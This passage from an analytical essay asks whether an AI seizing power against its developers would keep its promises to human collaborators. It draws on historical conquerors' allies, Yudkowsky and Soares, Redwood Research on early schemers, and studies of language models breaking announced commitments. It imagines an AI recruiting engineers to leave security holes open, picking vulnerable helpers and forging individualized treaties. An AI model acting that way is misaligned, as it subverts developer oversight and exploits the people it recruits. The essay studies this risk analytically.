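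Overrepresenting one empire can raise or lower the rate, depending on how that empire treated its allies. Spain had courts that heard its allies' claims and archives that kept them, so relying heavily on Spanish cases may make written privileges look more useful than they were elsewhere. As a check, giving each victor equal weight raises the ten-year figure for the coded allies only from 37 to about 41 percent, though seven of the ten victors contribute no more than two cases each.

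### How to build a better count

A better count would begin with attempted conquests, including failures, rather than with famous allies. Researchers could take every attempt by an outside army or a rising faction to seize a capital city in one region between, say, 1500 and 1900, or a random sample if there were too many to study. For each attempt, they would list everyone who gave substantial help and whatever the contender promised them, using sources written before anyone knew who would win.

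Researchers should judge what a victor promised an ally before they look up what happened to that ally. Someone who already knows that the victor destroyed the ally may unconsciously read more into a vague promise. Huth and Russett defended their own count on these grounds, arguing that good social science needs rules that do not depend on known outcomes. They were answering Lebow and Stein's objection that simple rules can miss what leaders intended, since a government may move troops for many reasons. Specialists could address both concerns by judging each promise in context and recording their judgement before they see the outcome.

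Many promises were never written down, so a count based on recorded promises would over-represent literate allies and conquerors who kept records. Researchers should list allies whose terms are unknown separately and check whether these allies fared better than similar groups that had not helped the conqueror. Written treaties may have protected allies, or they may only have been more common among allies already strong enough to demand them.

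Researchers also need to decide in advance when to judge outcomes and how to treat leaders and followers who fared differently. Ten years and two generations are reasonable intervals, but any would do as long as nobody chose them to suit a favourite case. Treating each chief and his people as two linked cases would preserve the difference between them, but the two should not count as independent.

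Researchers should report the share of promises kept as a range when some outcomes are unknown. Suppose they list 100 promises and find that victors kept 30 and broke 40, with the other 30 unknown. Dropping the unknown cases would give 43 percent, but the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 60 percent. Assumptions about why records are missing might narrow the range, but researchers should show how much of the narrowing comes from evidence and how much from assumption.

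Eight of the 27 coded allies had mixed outcomes after ten years. Counting them as rewarded raises the rewarded share from 37 to 67 percent, a far larger change than results from giving each victor equal weight. Both figures should be reported, because a single one would hide that many victors gave their allies part of what they owed them.

#### Do withdrawals belong in it?

If the question is how often a secure victor keeps its promises, the harkis and the Hmong belong in a separate count, because they did not help anyone win a lasting conquest. Seven of the coded allies had a patron that gave up the fight, made peace with the ally's enemy or pulled back its troops. None of the five whose outcome after ten years is known counts as rewarded. Leaving out all seven raises the share rewarded from ten of 27 (37 percent) to ten of 22 (45 percent).

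An ally deciding whether to help cannot know in advance whether its patron will win, lose or leave, so excluding withdrawals from the count would be as misleading as excluding failed conquests. Suppose a patron has a 50 percent chance of winning, a 30 percent chance of withdrawing and a 20 percent chance of being destroyed. If it would reward the ally 45 percent of the time after a victory, 10 percent after a withdrawal and never after its own destruction, the ally's overall chance of being rewarded is 25.5 percent. Counting only victories would put that chance at 45 percent, nearly twice as high.

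Reporting the outcomes separately is better than choosing a single rate for both questions. A narrower reference class makes the past cases more like the new one but leaves fewer of them. For instance, the rule that secure victors reward useful, unarmed allies rests on only two cases. A rate of 100 percent from two cases is weaker evidence than 45 percent from 22, even for someone in exactly the same position as the collaborators in those two cases.

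## What the record says about an AI's promises

An AI system seeking power against its developers' wishes might need people to help it. It might ask an engineer to leave a security hole open, or a company director to rent computers in his own name, and promise them wealth or safety once it is in control. No AI has yet been in a position to keep or break such a promise. How well the historical cases apply depends on whether an AI would have the reasons to reward its helpers that human victors had.

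### Carrying the four causes over

At least at first, people can switch off the computers an AI runs on. But armed strength would protect the AI's helpers only if people could still seriously damage the AI after it had won, and were willing to do so on the helpers' behalf. The willingness may be harder to secure, because an army that had opposed the AI from the start would be unlikely to fight to make it reward people who had helped it. An AI could also recruit its helpers privately, one at a time. They would then be in the same position as Rome's Italian allies before they combined, and might not even know of one another.

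If the AI ended up stronger than everyone else put together, like the partner with 13 against 3, 4 and 5 in the coalition model, human strength would stop mattering. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, the AI's choices become much more complicated. An AI that had only narrowly won, with armed states still opposing it, would have to worry about helpers changing sides. But it might also want to get rid of the engineer, who knows how it got in.

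Usefulness would matter for an AI's collaborators as it did for a conqueror's if they could still do work that the AI needed, that machines could not do more cheaply, and that people could refuse to do. Early on there might be plenty of such work, such as repairing power lines and signing contracts. How long it lasted would depend partly on how fast machines got cheaper. Suppose a helper costs the AI 20 a year, and a machine that could do the same job costs 50 a year now, with the cost halving every two years. The helper is cheaper for a little under three years. The Spanish Crown took decades to replace its encomenderos because it had to find, pay and supervise officials. An AI could copy its officials, although it would still have to build machines for physical work.

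A helper would be safer if another AI or a state remained a serious threat and the helper could affect the outcome of the contest. In a struggle between two advanced AI systems, most people might be like the Indian landowners in Lee's study, too weak to help win the war but able to cause trouble at home. The rivalry could then make them less safe. Helpers would also have many competitors, since an AI could make the same offer to anyone with an internet connection and choose whoever asked for the least in return.

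A victor has reason to protect its reputation for keeping promises only if it will need partners again. After a takeover, there would have to be someone whose help the AI still wanted, and who would hear about a broken promise and care about it. An AI that controlled communications could probably hide one. Other AIs would be harder to fool, and researchers already build agents that track one another's conduct. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) mentions RepuNet, which maintains reputations among language-model agents. But an AI that saw another AI cheat a human might conclude only that it cheats humans, and not expect to be cheated itself.

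These conditions would tend to hold or fail together. While the contest was undecided, the AI would probably need people, fear them and care what they thought of it. After a complete victory, it might have none of these reasons to reward its collaborators. The historical cases are therefore more informative about a narrow or slow AI victory than about an outright one.

### The case against trusting it

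*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the fullest argument that an AI would not reward its human collaborators. It discusses a bargain in which humanity lets a young AI grow into a *superintelligence*, a system far more capable than any human, in return for a good future. A recruit's bargain is smaller, but it also requires the humans to deliver first.

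Yudkowsky and Soares think such an AI would have neither honour nor a practical reason to keep its promises. They argue that people feel bound by promises because a good reputation helped our ancestors. Natural selection could not easily produce a creature that kept its word only when its reputation was at stake, so it produced a general dislike of cheating. AI developers use a different process, *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers to improve its performance. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this process would produce the same general dislike. If it did produce some preference about promises, they expect a very capable AI to satisfy it in a strange way that would not benefit the other party.

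They add that people often break their promises when one side is much stronger. Their examples are the treaties that European colonizers broke with Native Americans and the East India Company's bargain with Mir Jafar, after which the Company soon became the real ruler of Bengal. They argue that the colonizing powers saw themselves as playing the last round of the game, and that they had no spotless reputation to protect because other governments already did not fully trust them.

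If Anyone Builds It also concedes that Europeans mostly kept some of their deals, and that history has many examples of rulers who "generously rewarded even foreign supporters". It attributes this to how much people vary in honour. The coded cases suggest that much of it had other causes, since Spain still needed Tlaxcalan settlers and soldiers, and Britain still needed the Indian princes. If so, the concession should reassure an AI's helpers less than it seems to, because a takeover might remove the circumstances that led to those rewards. It also means that an AI without human honour might still reward its helpers if the circumstances were right. Mir Jafar is a mixed example too, since the Company later restored him.

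If Anyone Builds It's *Can’t we make the AI promise to be friendly?* also makes the practical half of the argument, which is that people cannot tell an AI that will keep a deal from one that won't. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and a salesman who knows which he has is asking $8,000. The buyer should pay only if the chance that the car works is at least 80 percent. If the salesman can see that the buyer has no way of telling, he may as well bring out a broken one. Likewise, people would treat both kinds of AI alike, so an AI gains nothing by being the kind that keeps deals.

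Yudkowsky and Soares accept that better information would change this. Their institute has studied programs that can read one another's code. One, FairBot, cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate in return. Two FairBots will cooperate even if their code is in different languages. People can't make such arrangements with a young AI because nobody can inspect it and prove what it would do as a superintelligence, but two superintelligences might be able to make them with each other. They could also build a third system that both trusted and hand power to it in small steps. A human helper would then be as exposed as the Iraqi Kurds were after the Algiers agreement.

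### A reward that costs almost nothing

Wu Sangui's reward cost the Qing the upkeep of an army. An AI that controlled the world's economy could keep a few thousand helpers in luxury with a tiny share of its resources. In the ledger, an AI that no longer needs, fears or has to impress anyone rewards its helpers as long as H is at least C + T. With C close to zero and the helpers too weak to be a threat, even a slight preference for keeping its word would be enough.

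*If Anyone Builds It* rejects this and argues that a superintelligence would not give up even small amounts of resources when it could simply lie. The disagreement is about H. If H is zero, the AI would not give even a tiny reward. If H is slightly above zero, the AI might give a modest reward but not an enormous one, so an ally promised a house would be safer than one promised a continent. T may not be negligible either, since living people might one day build a competing AI.

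A little goodwill could also go wrong. One question in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* is what would happen if humans tried to be kind to a weaker, very alien species that they had no reason to kill. Despite good intentions, they might cause something the species considered as bad as death. A specific promise reduces this risk because the helper has said what he wants, but an AI could still follow the wording without giving him what he meant.

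An AI with enough goodwill to look after its helpers might look after everyone else too, in which case the engineer would have been fine without betraying anyone. Helping leaves the engineer better off only if the AI would reward its helpers and neglect or harm other people.

### Human norms, and who would break them

Language models learn from human writing, much of which treats breaking a promise as wrong. In an April 2024 post in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett, who co-founded an AI startup, explains why he is more optimistic about AI than most people in the effective altruism movement. He expects even AIs with unintended goals to share human social and moral concepts and to trade within existing institutions. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that a weaker system that had learned to talk like an honourable person might keep its deals, but predicts that this would fail as the system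 became much more intelligent.

An AI that recruited people for an illegal takeover would not be a typical AI, however. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argues that today's AIs live up to human moral standards better than people do, but warns that the comparison has to be between the humans and the AIs that would actually seize power. This selection could have a large effect. Suppose that 90 percent of AI systems would keep their promises, and that 1 percent of those would try to seize power, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 systems, nine promise-keepers and 20 promise-breakers would make the attempt, so only 31 percent of the systems making offers to helpers would keep their promises. The arithmetic is the same as in the formula for missing records, except that here we see only the systems that try to seize power.

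The figures are invented. A system might also be careful to keep its word while believing that its developers had no right to control it, just as rebels against a government can be loyal to one another. But a general reputation for honesty among AI systems would be weak evidence about a system already deceiving its developers.

Some people might help an AI despite poor odds of being repaid. In an online exchange about AI takeover, one commenter imagined living under an oppressive alien species that was building AI. The commenter would probably side with the AI, thinking it might give something in return, whereas the aliens wouldn't repay a favour even if individual aliens wanted to. Someone replied that an AI able to make believable offers could just as well trade lawfully, by selling its labour and building up wealth. Another participant objected that an AI might keep small promises while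 people could still punish it and stop once they couldn't.

The commenter's reasoning resembles that of many historical allies. Tlaxcala could prefer Cortés to the Aztecs without thinking highly of him. This reasoning makes sense for someone whose alternative is very bad, but much less for someone living in reasonable comfort under a government that keeps most of its promises.

### Do current models keep their word?

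*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine language models would keep their promises in six simple games. Each model received the rules, the action each player had publicly announced, and a private choice of what to do. In one game, diners split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. The models departed from their announced actions in 56.6 percent of scenarios, usually to their own benefit. Another model read the written reasoning and usually found no sign that the model playing the game was aware of breaking a promise.

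The researchers had assigned the announcements, so the promises the models broke were not their own. The announcements were also non-binding, and a person playing for points might well ignore them too. A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested three models that wrote their own announcements and played ten rounds in groups of five. Each model first recorded a private plan, which let the researchers see whether it had intended to break its word.

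The results varied widely by game. Claude Opus 4.6 always kept its word in a game where the group's reward depends on the member who works least, but broke it 61.9 percent of the time in one where someone has to volunteer to take a loss. Llama 4 Maverick broke its word between 10.2 and 98.6 percent of the time. Where the models broke their word most often, more than 90 percent of the breaches already appeared in their private plans.

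Models sometimes broke fewer promises when a game was repeated. In the restaurant game, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round and 6 percent in the second, then settled at between 12 and 28 percent. It might have been responding to the results of deception, as the theory of reputation predicts, though Shi and colleagues warn that the change could instead reflect the wording of the prompts. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 got worse, breaking 10 percent of its announcements in the first round and more than 30 percent by the fifth.

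Frequent breaches did not always harm anyone. The Llama models usually said they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off and so was unlike betraying an ally.

When the researchers mixed different models, some treated announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting gap in payoffs lasted from the first round through the tenth. This weakens the hope that AIs would hold one another to their promises, since a system that never took announcements seriously has little reason to think worse of another for breaking one. An AI might also fail to deliver a reward because it had promised something beyond its power. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines this problem in current agents.

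In a collaborator's bargain, one party helps first and then loses all power to retaliate, and none of these games has that structure. A closer test would have people or other agents help a model, at some sacrifice to themselves, in return for a promised reward. The model would then decide whether to give the reward once they could no longer help or harm it. Researchers could vary how much the model had to give up to keep its promise and whether anyone else was watching. Even a model that always kept its promise in such a test might behave differently when the stakes were real, particularly if it could tell it was being tested.

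### One victor, one decision

If 1,000 people each help a different conqueror, and 40 percent of conquerors reward their helpers, about 400 people will be rewarded. If all 1,000 help the same AI, and there is a 40 percent chance that it rewards its helpers, then either all of them will be rewarded or, more likely, none will. Each person's chance is the same in both cases, but a family or country that sends many helpers to one AI has not spread its risk.

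The larger problem is that the 40 percent is an average over conquerors with different characters and needs, some of whom nearly always rewarded their collaborators and some of whom hardly ever did. An AI that took over would be one particular system in one particular situation. Applying the average to that AI assumes it is a random draw from the same population as Charles I of Spain and the directors of the East India Company, and there is little reason to think so.

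Under the earlier rule for grouped cases, an AI's helpers might count as little more than one case, because they would all depend on the same judgement. The AI could still reward some and discard others, as the Spaniards did with the two communities of Cañari. Helping several copies of the same system instead of one would add little protection if the copies reasoned alike.

Historical allies could also learn from one another's experience, as Huejotzingo did from Tlaxcala's, but nobody could find out how an AI had treated its helpers after an earlier takeover, because there would have been none. An AI might give small rewards promptly before a takeover, but one that planned to break its promises afterward would have good reason to do the same.

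### A promiser that chooses its audience

Some historical allies could choose which conqueror to help and avoid those known for breaking promises. An AI could instead choose its helpers, looking for people who were lonely, angry or in debt and passing over anyone who asked for a guarantee. Its helpers would then disproportionately be people it could break its promises to without consequences.

An AI could also shape what its helpers believed. Clive deceived Omichund with two versions of a treaty and a forged signature, but an AI could write a different treaty for every helper and produce evidence to support each one. A helper's confidence would then be weak evidence that the AI was honest. Suppose 40 percent of those who make promises are honest, and they convince their listeners 90 percent of the time. If dishonest ones succeed only 30 percent of the time, there is a 67 percent chance that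 a convinced listener is dealing with an honest one. If dishonest ones also succeed 90 percent of the time, that chance stays at 40 percent.

Payment in advance would help, as it would have helped Omichund. But money in the bank is worth having only while banks and courts work, and an AI that had taken over could undo most early payments. A helper could rely more on something he had already used, such as an operation for a sick child. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* discusses proposals for the reverse case, in which humans make offers to AIs, but those proposals assume that people stay in control.

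### Promises across successive systems

The AI that makes a promise may not be the one that takes control. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers systems that have goals their developers did not intend but are too weak to take over. More capable systems are likely to replace them soon. If one of those later took control, a human who had helped the earlier system would have to hope that the new one honoured a promise it had not made.

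Redwood Research considers ways an early system might benefit from a successor's victory and finds difficulties with each. The successor might happen to have the same goals, but this is unlikely if training can produce many different goals, and developers could deliberately vary the training. The successor might reward the early system for its help, but the two could not agree on terms beforehand because the successor would not exist yet. The early system might secretly influence its successor's training, but it would be attempting a task its own developers had already failed at, giving a system the goals they wanted, and would have to do so in secret with fewer chances to check the results.

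If an early system cannot count on its successor to reward it, it can hardly guarantee that the successor will reward its human helpers, whose connection to the successor is even less direct. *If Anyone Builds It* makes a similar point about a single system that grows, comparing it with an adult who does not feel bound by promises made at the age of four. The early system's promise could therefore fail even if it was sincere.

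If each new system has an 80 percent chance of taking on its predecessor's promises, a promise has a 33 percent chance of surviving five replacements. This assumes that the replacements are independent, which would be too pessimistic if the developers kept using the same methods and got similar systems each time.

Independent India likewise had not made Britain's promises to the princes. In Mexico, however, each new viceroy answered to the same Crown that had made the grants to Tlaxcala. Someone who helped an AI take over would want a similar authority above any later AI, but it is hard to see what that could be after a takeover.

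### From a historical range to a wider one

A reader who still wants a number could start with the coded cases. For human victors, the earlier counts and corrections put the share of collaborators rewarded after ten years at 23 to 67 percent, or about 20 to 70 percent rounded outwards.

The next step is to judge how likely it is that the pattern carries over at all. Call this chance *q*, the historical rate *h*, and the chance that the AI would pay if the pattern does not carry over *n*. Then

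**chance of reward after a victory = qh + (1 − q)n**

History provides a rough value for *h* but no information about *n*. Someone persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares would set *n* near zero, while someone with no view about it would have to allow for any value from zero to 100 percent.

| Chance that the pattern carries over (*q*) | If *n* is zero | If *n* could be anything |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 20–70 percent | 20–70 percent |
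| 50 percent | 10–35 percent | 10–85 percent |
| 20 percent | 4–14 percent | 4–94 percent |

The range in the bottom right-hand corner is almost useless for making a decision, because someone who doubts that the historical cases apply can learn little from them. The range beside it looks much more precise only because it assumes that *n* is zero. More historical cases would narrow *h* but would barely change the bottom row. Better evidence about *n* would have to come from studying AI systems themselves, for instance by finding ways to read their intentions.

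All of these figures assume that the AI wins. The early systems that Redwood Research considers have at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future, either directly or through a successor that shares their aims. If a reward depended on that success, a person who helped such a system would have at most about a 1 percent chance of receiving it, even if the system was certain to keep its word.
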